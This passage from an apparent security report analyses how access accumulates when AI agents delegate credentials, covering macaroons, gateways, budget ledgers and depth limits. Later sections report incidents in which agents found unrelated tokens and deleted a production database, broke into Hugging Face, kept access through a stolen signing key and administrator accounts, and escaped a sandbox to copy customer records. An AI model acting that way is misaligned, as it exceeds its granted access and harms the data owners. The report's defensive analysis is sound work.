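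Macaroons make delegation faster, but the time saved is small compared with the time an agent takes to complete a request. Adding a caveat, or restriction, took 56 microseconds in a server-side test by Birgisson and colleagues. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares a macaroon-based delegation system for agents with OAuth token exchange. Adding a restriction to a new token took 0.01 milliseconds with macaroons and 0.30 with OAuth. Once a token had 100 restrictions, the times were 0.18 and 0.45 milliseconds. A complete request in the prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language model accounted for about 10 of them. The system can delegate access without a central server, but it still contacts one to verify the token before each action.

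Because each token exchange goes through the authorisation server, the server can record that another agent has received access, which can help prevent orphaned credentials. When an agent narrows a macaroon by itself, the issuer has no record of the new token unless someone uses it. Until then, the only trace may be in the memory of the agent that made it.

### Systems that enforce the rule for agents

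Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a gateway between agents and their tools. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine checks it and, if the policy allows it, signs a short-lived token for that action and resource. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. An agent can delegate its token to a child under these conditions, where the primes mark the child's values:

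```
action′ = action     resource′ = resource
calls′ ≤ calls       expiry′ ≤ expiry
depth′ < depth
```

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain must end. The first line is stricter than the subset rule because it requires the resource to stay the same. The data agent could not narrow a token for the whole database to the sales table, so it would need to start with a token for that table.

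The parent signs each delegation. When the child uses its token, the gateway works back from the child to the root. At each step, it checks the signature and confirms that the limits are no wider than the parent's were at delegation and that nobody has revoked the token. It then checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. The gateway never relies on the result of an earlier check.

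The policy also has to state who may delegate to whom. The banking policy lets a supervisor delegate to a worker, with a maximum depth of three. Each delegation needs a rule for that pair of agent types, so a worker cannot pass the token to another worker unless the policy also allows it. The two workers may still exchange messages, but a message gives the recipient no authority to use tools.

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) relies on a central authority instead. The parent asks a kernel, a trusted program that holds the agents' private keys, for a certificate for its child. The kernel verifies the parent's chain of certificates back to a global registry, checks that the chain is not too deep and that the requested permissions are a subset of the parent's, and creates a key pair for the child. The registry then issues the certificate, which expires no later than the parent's. The system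 records the link between the two agents, so an investigator could find all of an agent's descendants. But everyone depends on the registry, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that compromising it would be catastrophic.

The table compares how thoroughly the researchers tested these two designs and Muruaga's. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are benchmarks that test whether hidden instructions can make an agent misuse its tools.

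| Design | Tests of delegation | Other results | Left untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTCAP, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4 | Attackers who adapt to the defence; delegation between separately run agents |
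| Bounded Agents, by Muruaga | Expected result in all 99 scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps; 23 were legitimate and 76 were not | Blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent; agents completed 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks, depending on the settings | Real deployments; adaptive attacks other than the 23 that the designer devised |
| InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues | None | None | Speed, resistance to attack and formal verification |

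The impressive percentages come from benchmarks about malicious instructions. They are good evidence that a gateway can stop a manipulated model's tool calls, but they hardly test delegation. The designers wrote the delegation tests, which are small. These tests indicate that the code implements the rule, but they are unlikely to include attacks that the designers overlooked. Nobody has yet checked Muruaga's proofs by machine. Zou and colleagues write that they prove InterSAGE's security properties, but they also call their work a positioning paper and defer formal verification, so its guarantees are best read as design goals.

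### Deciding what a child will need

The principle of least privilege gives each program "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted in *SkillScope*, 2026). An agent's parent has to guess what the job will involve. The sales agent, for example, may discover that refunds are in a separate table only after opening the first one. An administrator can study a conventional program and list what it needs, but a language model can behave like many different programs depending on its input, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out. *SkillScope* adds that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. An agent that sends details of a user's computer to an outside address may be doing what the user asked or leaking data, depending on the task.

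Permissions also often allow more than a task requires. Veski and colleagues give the example of an agent asked for the average salary of the developers on one project. The personnel service has no function for averages, so the agent needs permission to read individual records, which also lets it read the chief executive's salary. CAPMAS stores the original request in the token and uses a language model to check whether each action fits it. This might well catch a query about the chief executive, but the model could misjudge an action, so the limit is no longer guaranteed. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) considers it infeasible to list every operation an agent might need. It proposes limiting which resources the agent can reach and reusing the permissions that a company already has for its employees.

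If the scope is too narrow, the work fails. Progent, another system that restricts tool calls, can have a language model write the rules for each task. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it this way, agents completed 68.04% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, against 78.35% with AGENTCAP. The generated rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted. Muruaga tested Progent with hand-written rules and a different model, and it completed slightly more tasks than Muruaga's own system. Predicting the right rules therefore seems harder than enforcing them. People also make mistakes when they write rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that no agent could delete a customer under their own customer-service policy, because two of the rules for deletion contradicted each other.

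Most grants are too broad, probably because people notice when a task fails but not when a permission goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that classed 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows as over-privileged. Some unused permissions are justified, such as one for restoring backups in an emergency, but such cases can hardly explain why 99% of permissions go unused.

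Models also choose more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models picked such tools more often after a temporary failure, so a brief network fault could lead an agent to choose a more powerful tool. Telling models to be stricter may not help much, because they also grant too little access. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that the work required and also granted unused or sensitive ones.

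Some researchers want software to derive the scope from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could change an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. CAPMAS derives the scope with a small model trained to match requests to permissions. Choosing among more than 3,100 functions, it found every permission a request needed about 91% of the time and missed all of them in 2.1% of cases. That is a good result for one request. But if a company scoped the five agents in the quarterly report separately with 91% success each, and the errors were independent, all five would have what they needed in only about 62% of runs. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can make the software grant more than the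 user intended.

Alternatively, an agent can start with little access and request more when it needs it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting an agent's scope as its task evolves and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase. Muruaga's results give a rough idea of how much this helps. When the system refused every action that needed approval, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks than without restrictions. With simulated approvals, they completed 8.6 points fewer. The simulated approver agreed whenever approval was the only obstacle, so the experiment does not measure how often a real person would approve something harmful.

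*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) includes a user study, which found that people granted too much access and became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. The same paper presents a model that predicts each user's decisions. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, but accuracy was 66.9% for users with no history, which is too low to replace asking them. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. AGENTCAP's and Muruaga's evaluations counted completed tasks but not how often a person would have to answer a prompt.

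Sub-agents make it slower to get additional access. If the sales agent needs the refunds table and the data agent already has access to it, the data agent can issue it a new token. Otherwise, the data agent must first ask the report agent, which may have to ask the manager. A company that wants to avoid these delays will be tempted to give the report agent access to everything at the start.

### Access that the proof does not cover

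Even with well-chosen scopes, attenuation limits only what each agent may do with delegated authority. The travel coordinator could give four agents $1,500 each, and each grant would pass the check even though together they exceed $5,000. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system blocks listed combinations of actions, but when one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. The system also keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can read the files in one session and send them in another.

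Some attacks need only a single permitted action. InjecAgent has 510 cases in which the malicious instruction asks for a directly harmful action, and 60.4% of these still succeeded under Muruaga's system. The agent was allowed to take that type of action, and the system did not check the details, such as who would receive a payment.

The proof also does not limit how long access lasts, unless the scope includes an expiry date, as it does in AGENTCAP. A sub-agent whose permission to read one table never expires can keep reading it for years after the report is finished. The proof does not cover the costs agent's key to the accounting service at all, because an administrator created the key directly, outside any delegation chain. The key would still open the expense records even if every token in the company obeyed the subset rule.

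## How access adds up across many sub-agents

Even if every delegation in a company follows the subset rule, the agents together can gain more power than anyone intended. The rule applies to one parent and one child at a time, regardless of how many other children the parent has or whether the child also works for another parent.

### How quickly the numbers grow

Suppose every agent starts b others, down to d levels below the first agent. The first level below it has b agents, the next has b², and so on:

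```
total = 1 + b + b² + ... + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)     if b > 1
```

If each parent agent creates five sub-agents (b = 5) and there are four levels below the first agent (d = 4), the total is 781 agents. If each has three credentials of its own, the company must track 2,343 credentials. About 80% of the agents (625) are at the bottom level, furthest from the person who approved the work.

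The formula gives a maximum, and most real trees will be far smaller because many agents never start another. But larger trees tend to leave more credentials behind, even when clean-up works well. If software removes each credential with 99% reliability, and failures are independent, it will remove all 15 credentials of a five-agent system about 86% of the time. In a system of 781 agents with 2,343 credentials, it will leave about 23 behind on average. If all 781 agents shared one key, there would be only one credential to withdraw, but copies of it might remain in up to 781 places.

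The risk of accidents adds up in the same way. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) points out that each agent with authority to act adds another opportunity for an irreversible failure. If each of the 781 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one would be about 54%. If only ten of them could do anything irreversible, it would be about 1%. The paper proposes a single risk budget for the whole tree, which a branch draws on when it receives authority to take irreversible actions. Agents confined to a sandbox could then multiply fairly freely, since they would add computing costs but little danger.

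### Budgets that multiply

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give an example of a limit that fails when an agent creates successors. The agent is allowed to submit payments, spend up to 100 units and run as one program at a time. It produces two successors with harmless code changes, and a checker approves each one separately. If each successor receives the original agent's permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and run as two programs at once, although neither has exceeded its own limit.

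The successors Zhu and Wang describe are new versions of an agent that rewrites its own software, not sub-agents, but the same arithmetic applies. If each of the 781 agents in the tree inherited the 100-unit limit, together they could spend 78,100 units.

The subset rule misses this because it treats authority as a set, and combining two identical sets adds nothing. That works for permission to read the sales tables, which is the same whether one agent has it or two, but two agents that may each spend 100 units can spend 200 between them. Even a careful design can allow this mistake. AGENTCAP's delegation conditions, for example, allow a child no more calls than its parent. Unless the gateway also counts calls against the original token, a parent with ten calls could give ten to each of five children.

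Anything that agents use up therefore needs a rule about sums:

```
parent's own spending + sum of children's budgets ≤ parent's budget
```

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that this rule limits spending across a whole tree of agents. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If every child's branch stays within that child's budget, the parent's branch costs at most the parent's own spending plus the children's budgets, and the rule keeps that total within the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the root. Retries draw on the same pool, so a parent cannot get more money by restarting a failed child.

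The proof assumes that software can stop an agent before it overspends, which is not always possible. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes an earlier system, Agent Contracts, that applied the sum rule to a three-agent pipeline working on 50 topics and recorded no violations. But the system's monitor checks spending only between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before its cost is known.

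Dividing a budget can also waste some of it. If agents pass on everything they have in equal shares, 100 units shrink to 0.16 for each of the 625 agents at the bottom. An agent whose task is harder than expected then has to stop or ask for more, even if its siblings have plenty left. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, reduces this waste by treating a child's budget as a loan. It refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan to the parent when the child retires. Its proof of the budget limit covers one batch of loans at a time, not the whole tree. A single account shared by all the agents would also avoid the waste, but one runaway agent could empty it.

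### Permissions that combine

In the other half of Zhu and Wang's example, one successor can still read sensitive data and the other can still send data to outside addresses, so together they can leak data that neither could leak alone. In the quarterly report example, this could happen if the sales agent read customer records and passed a summary to an agent that can email people outside the company. Reid and colleagues list this as a danger of agent populations, which may acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses" and that no principal approved.

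The attenuation proof still holds, because the original grant included both permissions. The manager may have expected one trusted agent to use both permissions with some judgement, or may never have thought about the combination.

Permissions can also combine to allow more than intended when software stores their parts separately. Suppose a company lets its agents pay supplier A up to $10,000 and supplier B up to $100. A system that records the permitted suppliers in one list and the highest permitted amount in another would accept a $10,000 payment to supplier B. Zhu and Wang therefore want each permission to describe a complete action, including the operation, resource, destination, purpose, amount and origin of the data. Under their proposal, a single agent must have permission for the complete action and cannot assemble it from parts that belong to different agents.

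This works well for payments, where the supplier and amount are in the request, but less reliably for leaks. If the sales agent rewrites the customer records as a paragraph of ordinary text, the software can block the email only if it can trace that paragraph back to the records.

An agent can also collect authority from several roots. Suppose the manager lets the data agent read expenses for the quarterly report, and the head of personnel lets the same agent read salaries for a hiring plan. Each person delegates only part of their own authority, but the agent now has a combination of permissions that neither person granted. It could use the salary permission while working for the manager, perhaps because a request about "staff costs" was ambiguous.

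The number of possible permission pairs grows quickly as an agent receives more grants. If ten people each give an agent ten different permissions, the agent has 100 permissions, which form 4,950 pairs. Only 450 of those pairs lie within one person's grant, so someone reviewing a single grant would not see the other 4,500. Muruaga's results have already shown how much can go wrong when a list of forbidden pairs has a gap.

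OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation for an open-source agent program, describes a simple way that access adds up. A sub-agent gets the logins stored for its own agent type, plus a shared set as a fallback. No setting can keep the shared set from an agent. A developer who sets up an agent with one harmless login may therefore have given it several more.

A safer design would keep each person's grant in a separate token and require the agent to use only the relevant one for each request. Starting a separate agent for each person would be safer still, since the agents would not share a conversation or working files. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by giving every agent exactly one parent. If two branches contribute to one action, either one agent's existing grant must permit the whole action or someone must issue a new grant. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation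 in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, however, lets an agent receive budget from several parents in one transaction that deducts each parent's share. This exception is reasonable because adding sums of money does not create a new kind of action.

### Credentials that start a new chain

Some agents have permission to create accounts or keys. For example, an agent that sets up cloud servers may need to create a service account for each one. Creating accounts this way can bypass attenuation entirely, because the service's settings determine the new account's access, which need not derive from the agent's own scope.

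Suppose the data agent can manage accounts on the company's database but has no permission to read payroll. It creates an account called "backup", gives it access to every table and generates a password. The agent's permission to manage accounts covered each action, and its token gained no new permissions. But anyone with the password can now read payroll. In the database, the account is valid and has no parent, so the password will keep working after the data agent's token expires.

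Creating a credential does not always have this effect. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes SPKI, a certificate system in which the holder of a delegable permission can create a new cryptographic key and delegate the permission to it. The new key's authority still comes from the holder's certificate, so a service can trace it and the subset rule still applies. The danger comes from credentials that a service accepts without checking a chain of delegation.

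A company can allow for this by treating permission to create accounts as permission to use all the access those accounts could have. If the data agent can create an account that reads payroll, the reviewer should assume that the data agent can read payroll. If the new account could also create accounts, the reviewer has to add the access those accounts could have, and continue until there is no new access to add. Many administrative agents would then be listed as having nearly unlimited access, which is probably accurate.

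In both *L3M* and Zhu and Wang's system, only someone outside a chain can start it. In *L3M*, a human's grant is a root that no agent can write. Zhu and Wang require a new root to come from an issuer the agent does not control, along with independent evidence about the agent. Their system also checks who controls each approver, so an agent cannot approve itself under several names. These rules would stop the data agent from registering "backup" as a new root, but they would not make the database reject the password. The company would also have to send account creation and database logins through the controlled path.

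### A ledger that divides authority

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger, a record outside the agents' control that divides authority among an agent's successors instead of copying it. For each agent version, the ledger stores its single parent, its permissions and its budget, along with everything it has spent. Another program, the broker, consults the ledger before every protected action. When an agent splits into two or more successors, the ledger does the following:

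1. It confirms that the agent is still active and subtracts what the agent has spent from its budget.
2. It checks that the successors' budgets add up to no more than the remainder, and that they do not have the same permission twice.
3. It checks that someone independent of the agent has approved each successor.
4. In one transaction, it deactivates the agent and activates the successors.

The total always has to satisfy this condition:

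```
everything spent since the original grant
    + everything that active agents may still spend  ≤  the original grant
```

For example, an agent that has used 25 units of a 100-unit grant can pass on at most 75 to its successors, perhaps 40 to one and 35 to another. If the first successor uses 30 of its 40 units and a new version replaces it, the new version gets at most 10. Restoring an old copy of the agent does not restore its old budget, because the copy counts as a new agent in the ledger. A second limit caps what all active agents together can do at one time, even if a new grant later replaces the original.

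The ledger makes the handover in one transaction because a crash between two separate steps could leave both the old agent and its successors active. If the ledger is unreachable, the broker refuses new actions. This is safe, but a network fault can then stop every agent that depends on the ledger.

Ordinary sub-agents fit this design awkwardly because a successor replaces its parent, whereas the data agent needs to keep working after it starts the sales agent. The company could treat this as a split into the sales agent and a new version of the data agent. However, two active agents in the prototype cannot have the same permission, so the data agent would have to give up reading the sales tables while the sales agent had that permission. The general model can count several holders of one permission, but Zhu and Wang have not built that version. A finished successor also cannot return unspent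 budget to its parent, because the ledger never reactivates the parent.

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 decisions, of which it should allow 14 and refuse 18. They sent each decision to the ledger in two formats, as a direct call and as a message in a queue. All 64 results were correct. They also compared the ledger with four simpler rules:

| Rule | Correct out of 32 | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
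| Accept anything from a session that is still valid | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Refuse any agent whose software has changed | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate requests |
| Check each successor against its own ceiling | 29 | Missed copying between siblings and two violations involving an agent's ancestry |
| Revoke access along delegation paths | 23 | Missed nine cases, including weakened controls and overlap between old and new agents |
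| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 | None |

Separate ceilings scored 29 out of 32, nearly as well as the ledger, mostly because of the choice of cases. Twenty-four cases concern changes to one agent, such as new code or a different model, and only two are attacks in which a population tries to multiply its authority. The simple rules are also abstractions that Zhu and Wang wrote down, not products that they ran. The comparison supports their logical point that separate ceilings can miss duplicated budgets, but it does not show how often this would matter in practice.

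The prototype did well in tests of its record-keeping. Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points during a handover. It always recovered to a complete state, 12 times to the one before the handover and four times to the one after it. When two successors competed to replace an agent, only one took over in each of the 32 possible orderings, and the ledger rejected the old agent. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records of the original tests and rejected 28 altered ones, even though the testers had recalculated the codes that would normally reveal tampering. The prototype also passed 12 tests of specific rules. In one, an agent had spent 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

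Zhu and Wang then connected the prototype to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it made all 32 decisions correctly with each. These tests involved little self-modification. OurArk produced a descendant, but the testers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a fixed edit they had written and did not run its open-ended evolution. The prototype also does not authenticate its callers or verify cryptographic signatures. Most importantly, none of the 32 cases combines reading sensitive data with sending it out, and the prototype has no general rule against dangerous combinations. The evidence for the ledger is therefore much stronger for budgets than for combined permissions.

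All of Zhu and Wang's guarantees depend on every protected action going through the broker. The costs agent can bypass the broker by sending its accounting key straight to the accounting service. The ledger would then still balance but omit everything the agent did there. To prevent this, the company could store the key in the broker so that agents never receive it, or have the accounting service accept calls only from the broker. Either change would probably improve security more than the ledger's arithmetic, though neither would stop two agents from spending the same budget twice.

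### Limits on depth and number

A company could instead limit how far agents can delegate. SPKI's designers disagreed about this in the 1990s. Some wanted no limit, because someone who cannot delegate a permission can still lend out their key or carry out requests for others. Others wanted a yes/no flag for whether a permission could be delegated. For example, the US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare software exportable but would not want them to pass that power on. A third group wanted a number that set the maximum depth of delegation.

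The designers started with a depth number but switched to the flag. According to Ellison, they could not predict the right depth, because someone might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth number also would not limit how widely a permission spread, because "there is no control on the width of the delegation tree". Both objections apply to agents, since a parent can rarely predict how many layers a task will need and can start a hundred children without going any deeper.

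The certificates that identify websites do have a depth number. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) adapts their format, X.509, for use on the internet. When one certification authority authorises another to issue certificates, the certificate it issues can limit how many more authorities may follow. Mozilla's certificate-checking source file *pkix_pl_basicconstraints.h* defines this limit as the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow in a valid path. The count excludes certificates that an authority issues to itself, which leaves room for the kind of extra key that worried SPKI's designers. An authority with a limit of zero cannot create further authorities, but it can still issue any number of website certificates.

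A fixed depth limit suits certification authorities better than agents. Certification authorities change slowly, so someone can plan the chain in advance, whereas an agent may decide to add a layer halfway through a task.

Agent products now limit how deeply sub-agents can nest and how many agents can run at once. The figures for Claude Code's ordinary sub-agents are from November 2026, OpenClaw's from October and Codex's from May. Claude Code also has workflows, in which a script starts many agents. The guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives the limits for workflows as of July.

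| Product | Default depth below the main agent | Default number at once | Limit on the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, ordinary sub-agents | 3 | 20 per session | None |
| Claude Code, workflows | Not stated | 16 per run | 1,000 per run |
| Codex | 1 | 6 open agent threads | Not stated |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children for each agent | Not stated |

OpenClaw's limit on sub-agents is much looser than Claude Code's, although the number is smaller. Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once across a whole session. OpenClaw allows each agent five children of its own, and children at lower levels do not count toward the main agent's five. With a depth of five, the formula gives 3,906 agents at once, including the main one. If a user raised the allowance to its maximum of 20, the total would be about 3.4 million. Computing costs would stop a tree long before it grew that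 large, but the limit would not. This is the same problem as the duplicated budget, applied to the number of agents instead of money.

Claude Code can exceed its limit of 20 running sub-agents in some cases. Anthropic does not enforce the limit in sessions that use a high-effort setting called ultracode, and resuming a finished sub-agent does not trigger the check. Users can also change the limit to any positive number. These exceptions are reasonable if the limit is meant to manage computing load, but they make it unreliable as a limit on access.

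A depth limit prevents endless recursion and keeps delegation chains short enough for a person to read. With five children per agent, reducing the depth from four to one cuts the maximum from 781 agents to six. But if an agent can have unlimited children, it can start 780 directly and reach 781 agents at depth one. An agent at the limit can also send work to agents that already exist, much as SPKI's designers expected people to carry out requests for others. If it can run shell commands, it may be able to start a new main session whose depth begins at zero.

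Limiting how many agents run at once does not prevent access from building up over time either. Suppose a session always has 20 sub-agents running, and each finishes in ten minutes. The session gets through 2,880 sub-agents in a day without exceeding its limit. If each receives one new credential when it starts, the number still valid at any moment is the rate of issue multiplied by the credential's lifetime:

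| Lifetime of each credential | Valid at any moment | Belonging to agents that have finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 100 |
| 90 days | 259,200 | 259,180 |

The rows differ only in how long credentials last, while the depth and number of running agents stay the same. A company worried about leftover access would therefore gain more by shortening credential lifetimes than by removing a layer of sub-agents. *L3M* takes a related approach by making the right to start sub-agents a permission with three levels. An agent may start none, only those that retire when the call that started them returns, or ones that persist. Most of the work in the quarterly report would need only the middle level, though retiring a sub-agent does not by itself withdraw its credentials.

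## Credentials that agents find and use without being given them

Ordinary software uses only the credentials its developer configured, so an old password in a forgotten file could sit unused and harmless for years. An agent with shell access that is struggling to finish a task may open that file, recognise the password and try it. The subset rule cannot limit the access it gains, because that access comes from outside any delegation chain.

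An agent's real reach therefore depends on what it can read as well as what its parent delegated. If A₀ is the delegated scope, access can grow in steps:

```
Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ (scope of every working credential that the agent can read with Aₖ)
```

Suppose the writing agent in the quarterly-report example runs on a machine where it can read a configuration file containing the service account's password. With that password, it can access the main database. If someone has saved the accounting key in a table there, the agent can also access the expense records. Its access stops expanding only when the data it can newly read contains no new credentials.

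### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that these firms were using. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

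The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk. It searched for an API token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token existed so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains. But according to Crane, Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so this one could also delete production data, and Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token. The deletion took one API call and nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

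When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an answer afterwards and may produce a plausible story. The written rules against destructive commands did exist, but they did not prevent the deletion.

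Accounts of the backups seem to conflict, partly because Crane wrote before the outcome was known. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the deletion removed those too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer. PocketOS spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, attributes the recovery to off-site disaster backups. That would reconcile the accounts, because Railway would have had copies other than the customer backups deleted with the volume.

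But in a public support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. Railway (2026) has since extended it to the API, and says the PocketOS case prompted the change. Mistaken deletions through the API can now be reversed, but an agent that finds a token could still use it to read or alter the data. According to daily.dev's summary of a Railway blog post, the company is also working on how users set token scopes, and its hosted connection for agents uses short-lived tokens.

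People also disagree about who gave the agent its access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to let an AI agent into the production environment. Crane says there was no such decision, since the agent was working in staging and Crane did not know what the token could do. Railway describes a long-lived token with access to the whole account, which the agent found on a developer's machine. These descriptions are compatible if letting an agent read a developer's files counts as giving it every credential in them. That is probably the safest assumption, although few developers think of it that way when they start a coding agent.

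### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both with their usual cyber safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of models' ability to exploit software flaws.

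OpenAI's later technical report gives the most detail on the credentials.

| Credential | How the agents got it | What they used it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shared login to OpenAI's internal store of software packages | OpenAI gave it to them for installing software | From May, leaving messages and files for other agents |
| A user's login at an unnamed storage service | It was in a public archive of pasted text | Storing data, tools and further credentials, 9 to 13 July |
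| 14 Hugging Face user tokens with write access | One agent found them in a public dataset on 10 July | Publishing material on Hugging Face as those users |
| Hugging Face's own production credentials | Agents took them from compromised servers from 11 July | Reaching cloud systems, the private network, source code and staff messaging |

The user tokens worked because their owners had exposed them and nobody had revoked them. OpenAI's agents had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May and found six more on 26 May, in work that OpenAI has not connected to the July intrusion. Cleaning up old secrets would not have removed the production credentials, because Hugging Face's servers needed them to run. The agents also needed previously unknown software flaws to reach those credentials. Their access then grew according to the formula above, as one credential opened a store that held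 the next.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's network for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked and replaced the credentials, and advised users to replace their own tokens. Activity also fell because many of the agents' test runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). That investigation is based on six days that researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

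Access that agents gained in one run could still be used after the run ended. On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package store used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found the key material, and the code for using it, where the earlier agents had left them. They made a new administrator token, which the store accepted. Revoking the earlier tokens would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key can make more. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, including one that had existed for about eight hours. Agents had also obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, although the tests lasted days.

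The hundreds of agents involved in the intrusion were not sub-agents in this report's sense, because OpenAI had started them separately and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agent that found the 14 tokens posted them on the board for everyone. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. This formed something like a delegation tree, but without parents, grants or any record outside the board. A ledger that tracks each agent's parent would have listed hundreds of unrelated agents. Stopping one agent and all its descendants would have left the others with the same tokens.

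### A development password at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and identity software to other companies. On 30 October 2026, it discovered that someone had been copying customer records from an internal tool used by its sales staff. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, attributed the activity to an AI-assisted attack framework. A security researcher then came forward and said that their agent, built with the ARTEX security-testing framework, had reached WorkOS by accident during a benchmark. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs.

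The agent did not need to find a stored secret in this incident. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the tool accepted a weak credential meant for developers working on their own computers, and the agent got in because that credential was predictable. The credential still worked because nothing in WorkOS's process had stopped it from going live with the tool, which ran on an older internal platform that the company was replacing. The tool was also reachable from the open internet and did not limit the rate of requests.

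The first confirmed access was on 25 October and the bulk copying was on 30 October, so the credential worked for at least five days before anyone noticed. After the copying had finished, an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS took the tool off the internet that day, and by the end of the next day it had revoked or replaced the credentials for the services connected to the tool. It also removed the login route that accepted the weak credential, as the news site Bot Mutiny reports in *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). The agent had obtained contact details, account histories and summaries of sales and support conversations. The researcher told WorkOS they had deleted the data and shared none of it.

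WorkOS replaced the connected credentials even though the agent had authenticated only to the sales tool. That tool drew on customer-relations and support systems, and whoever controls such a tool may be able to use or copy its logins to them. WorkOS therefore had to assume that the agent could reach those systems too.

### How often models do this

The three incidents were noticed because something went wrong, so they do not show how often agents use credentials they find. Controlled tests can measure this, although most of the published figures cover a broader range of misbehaviour.

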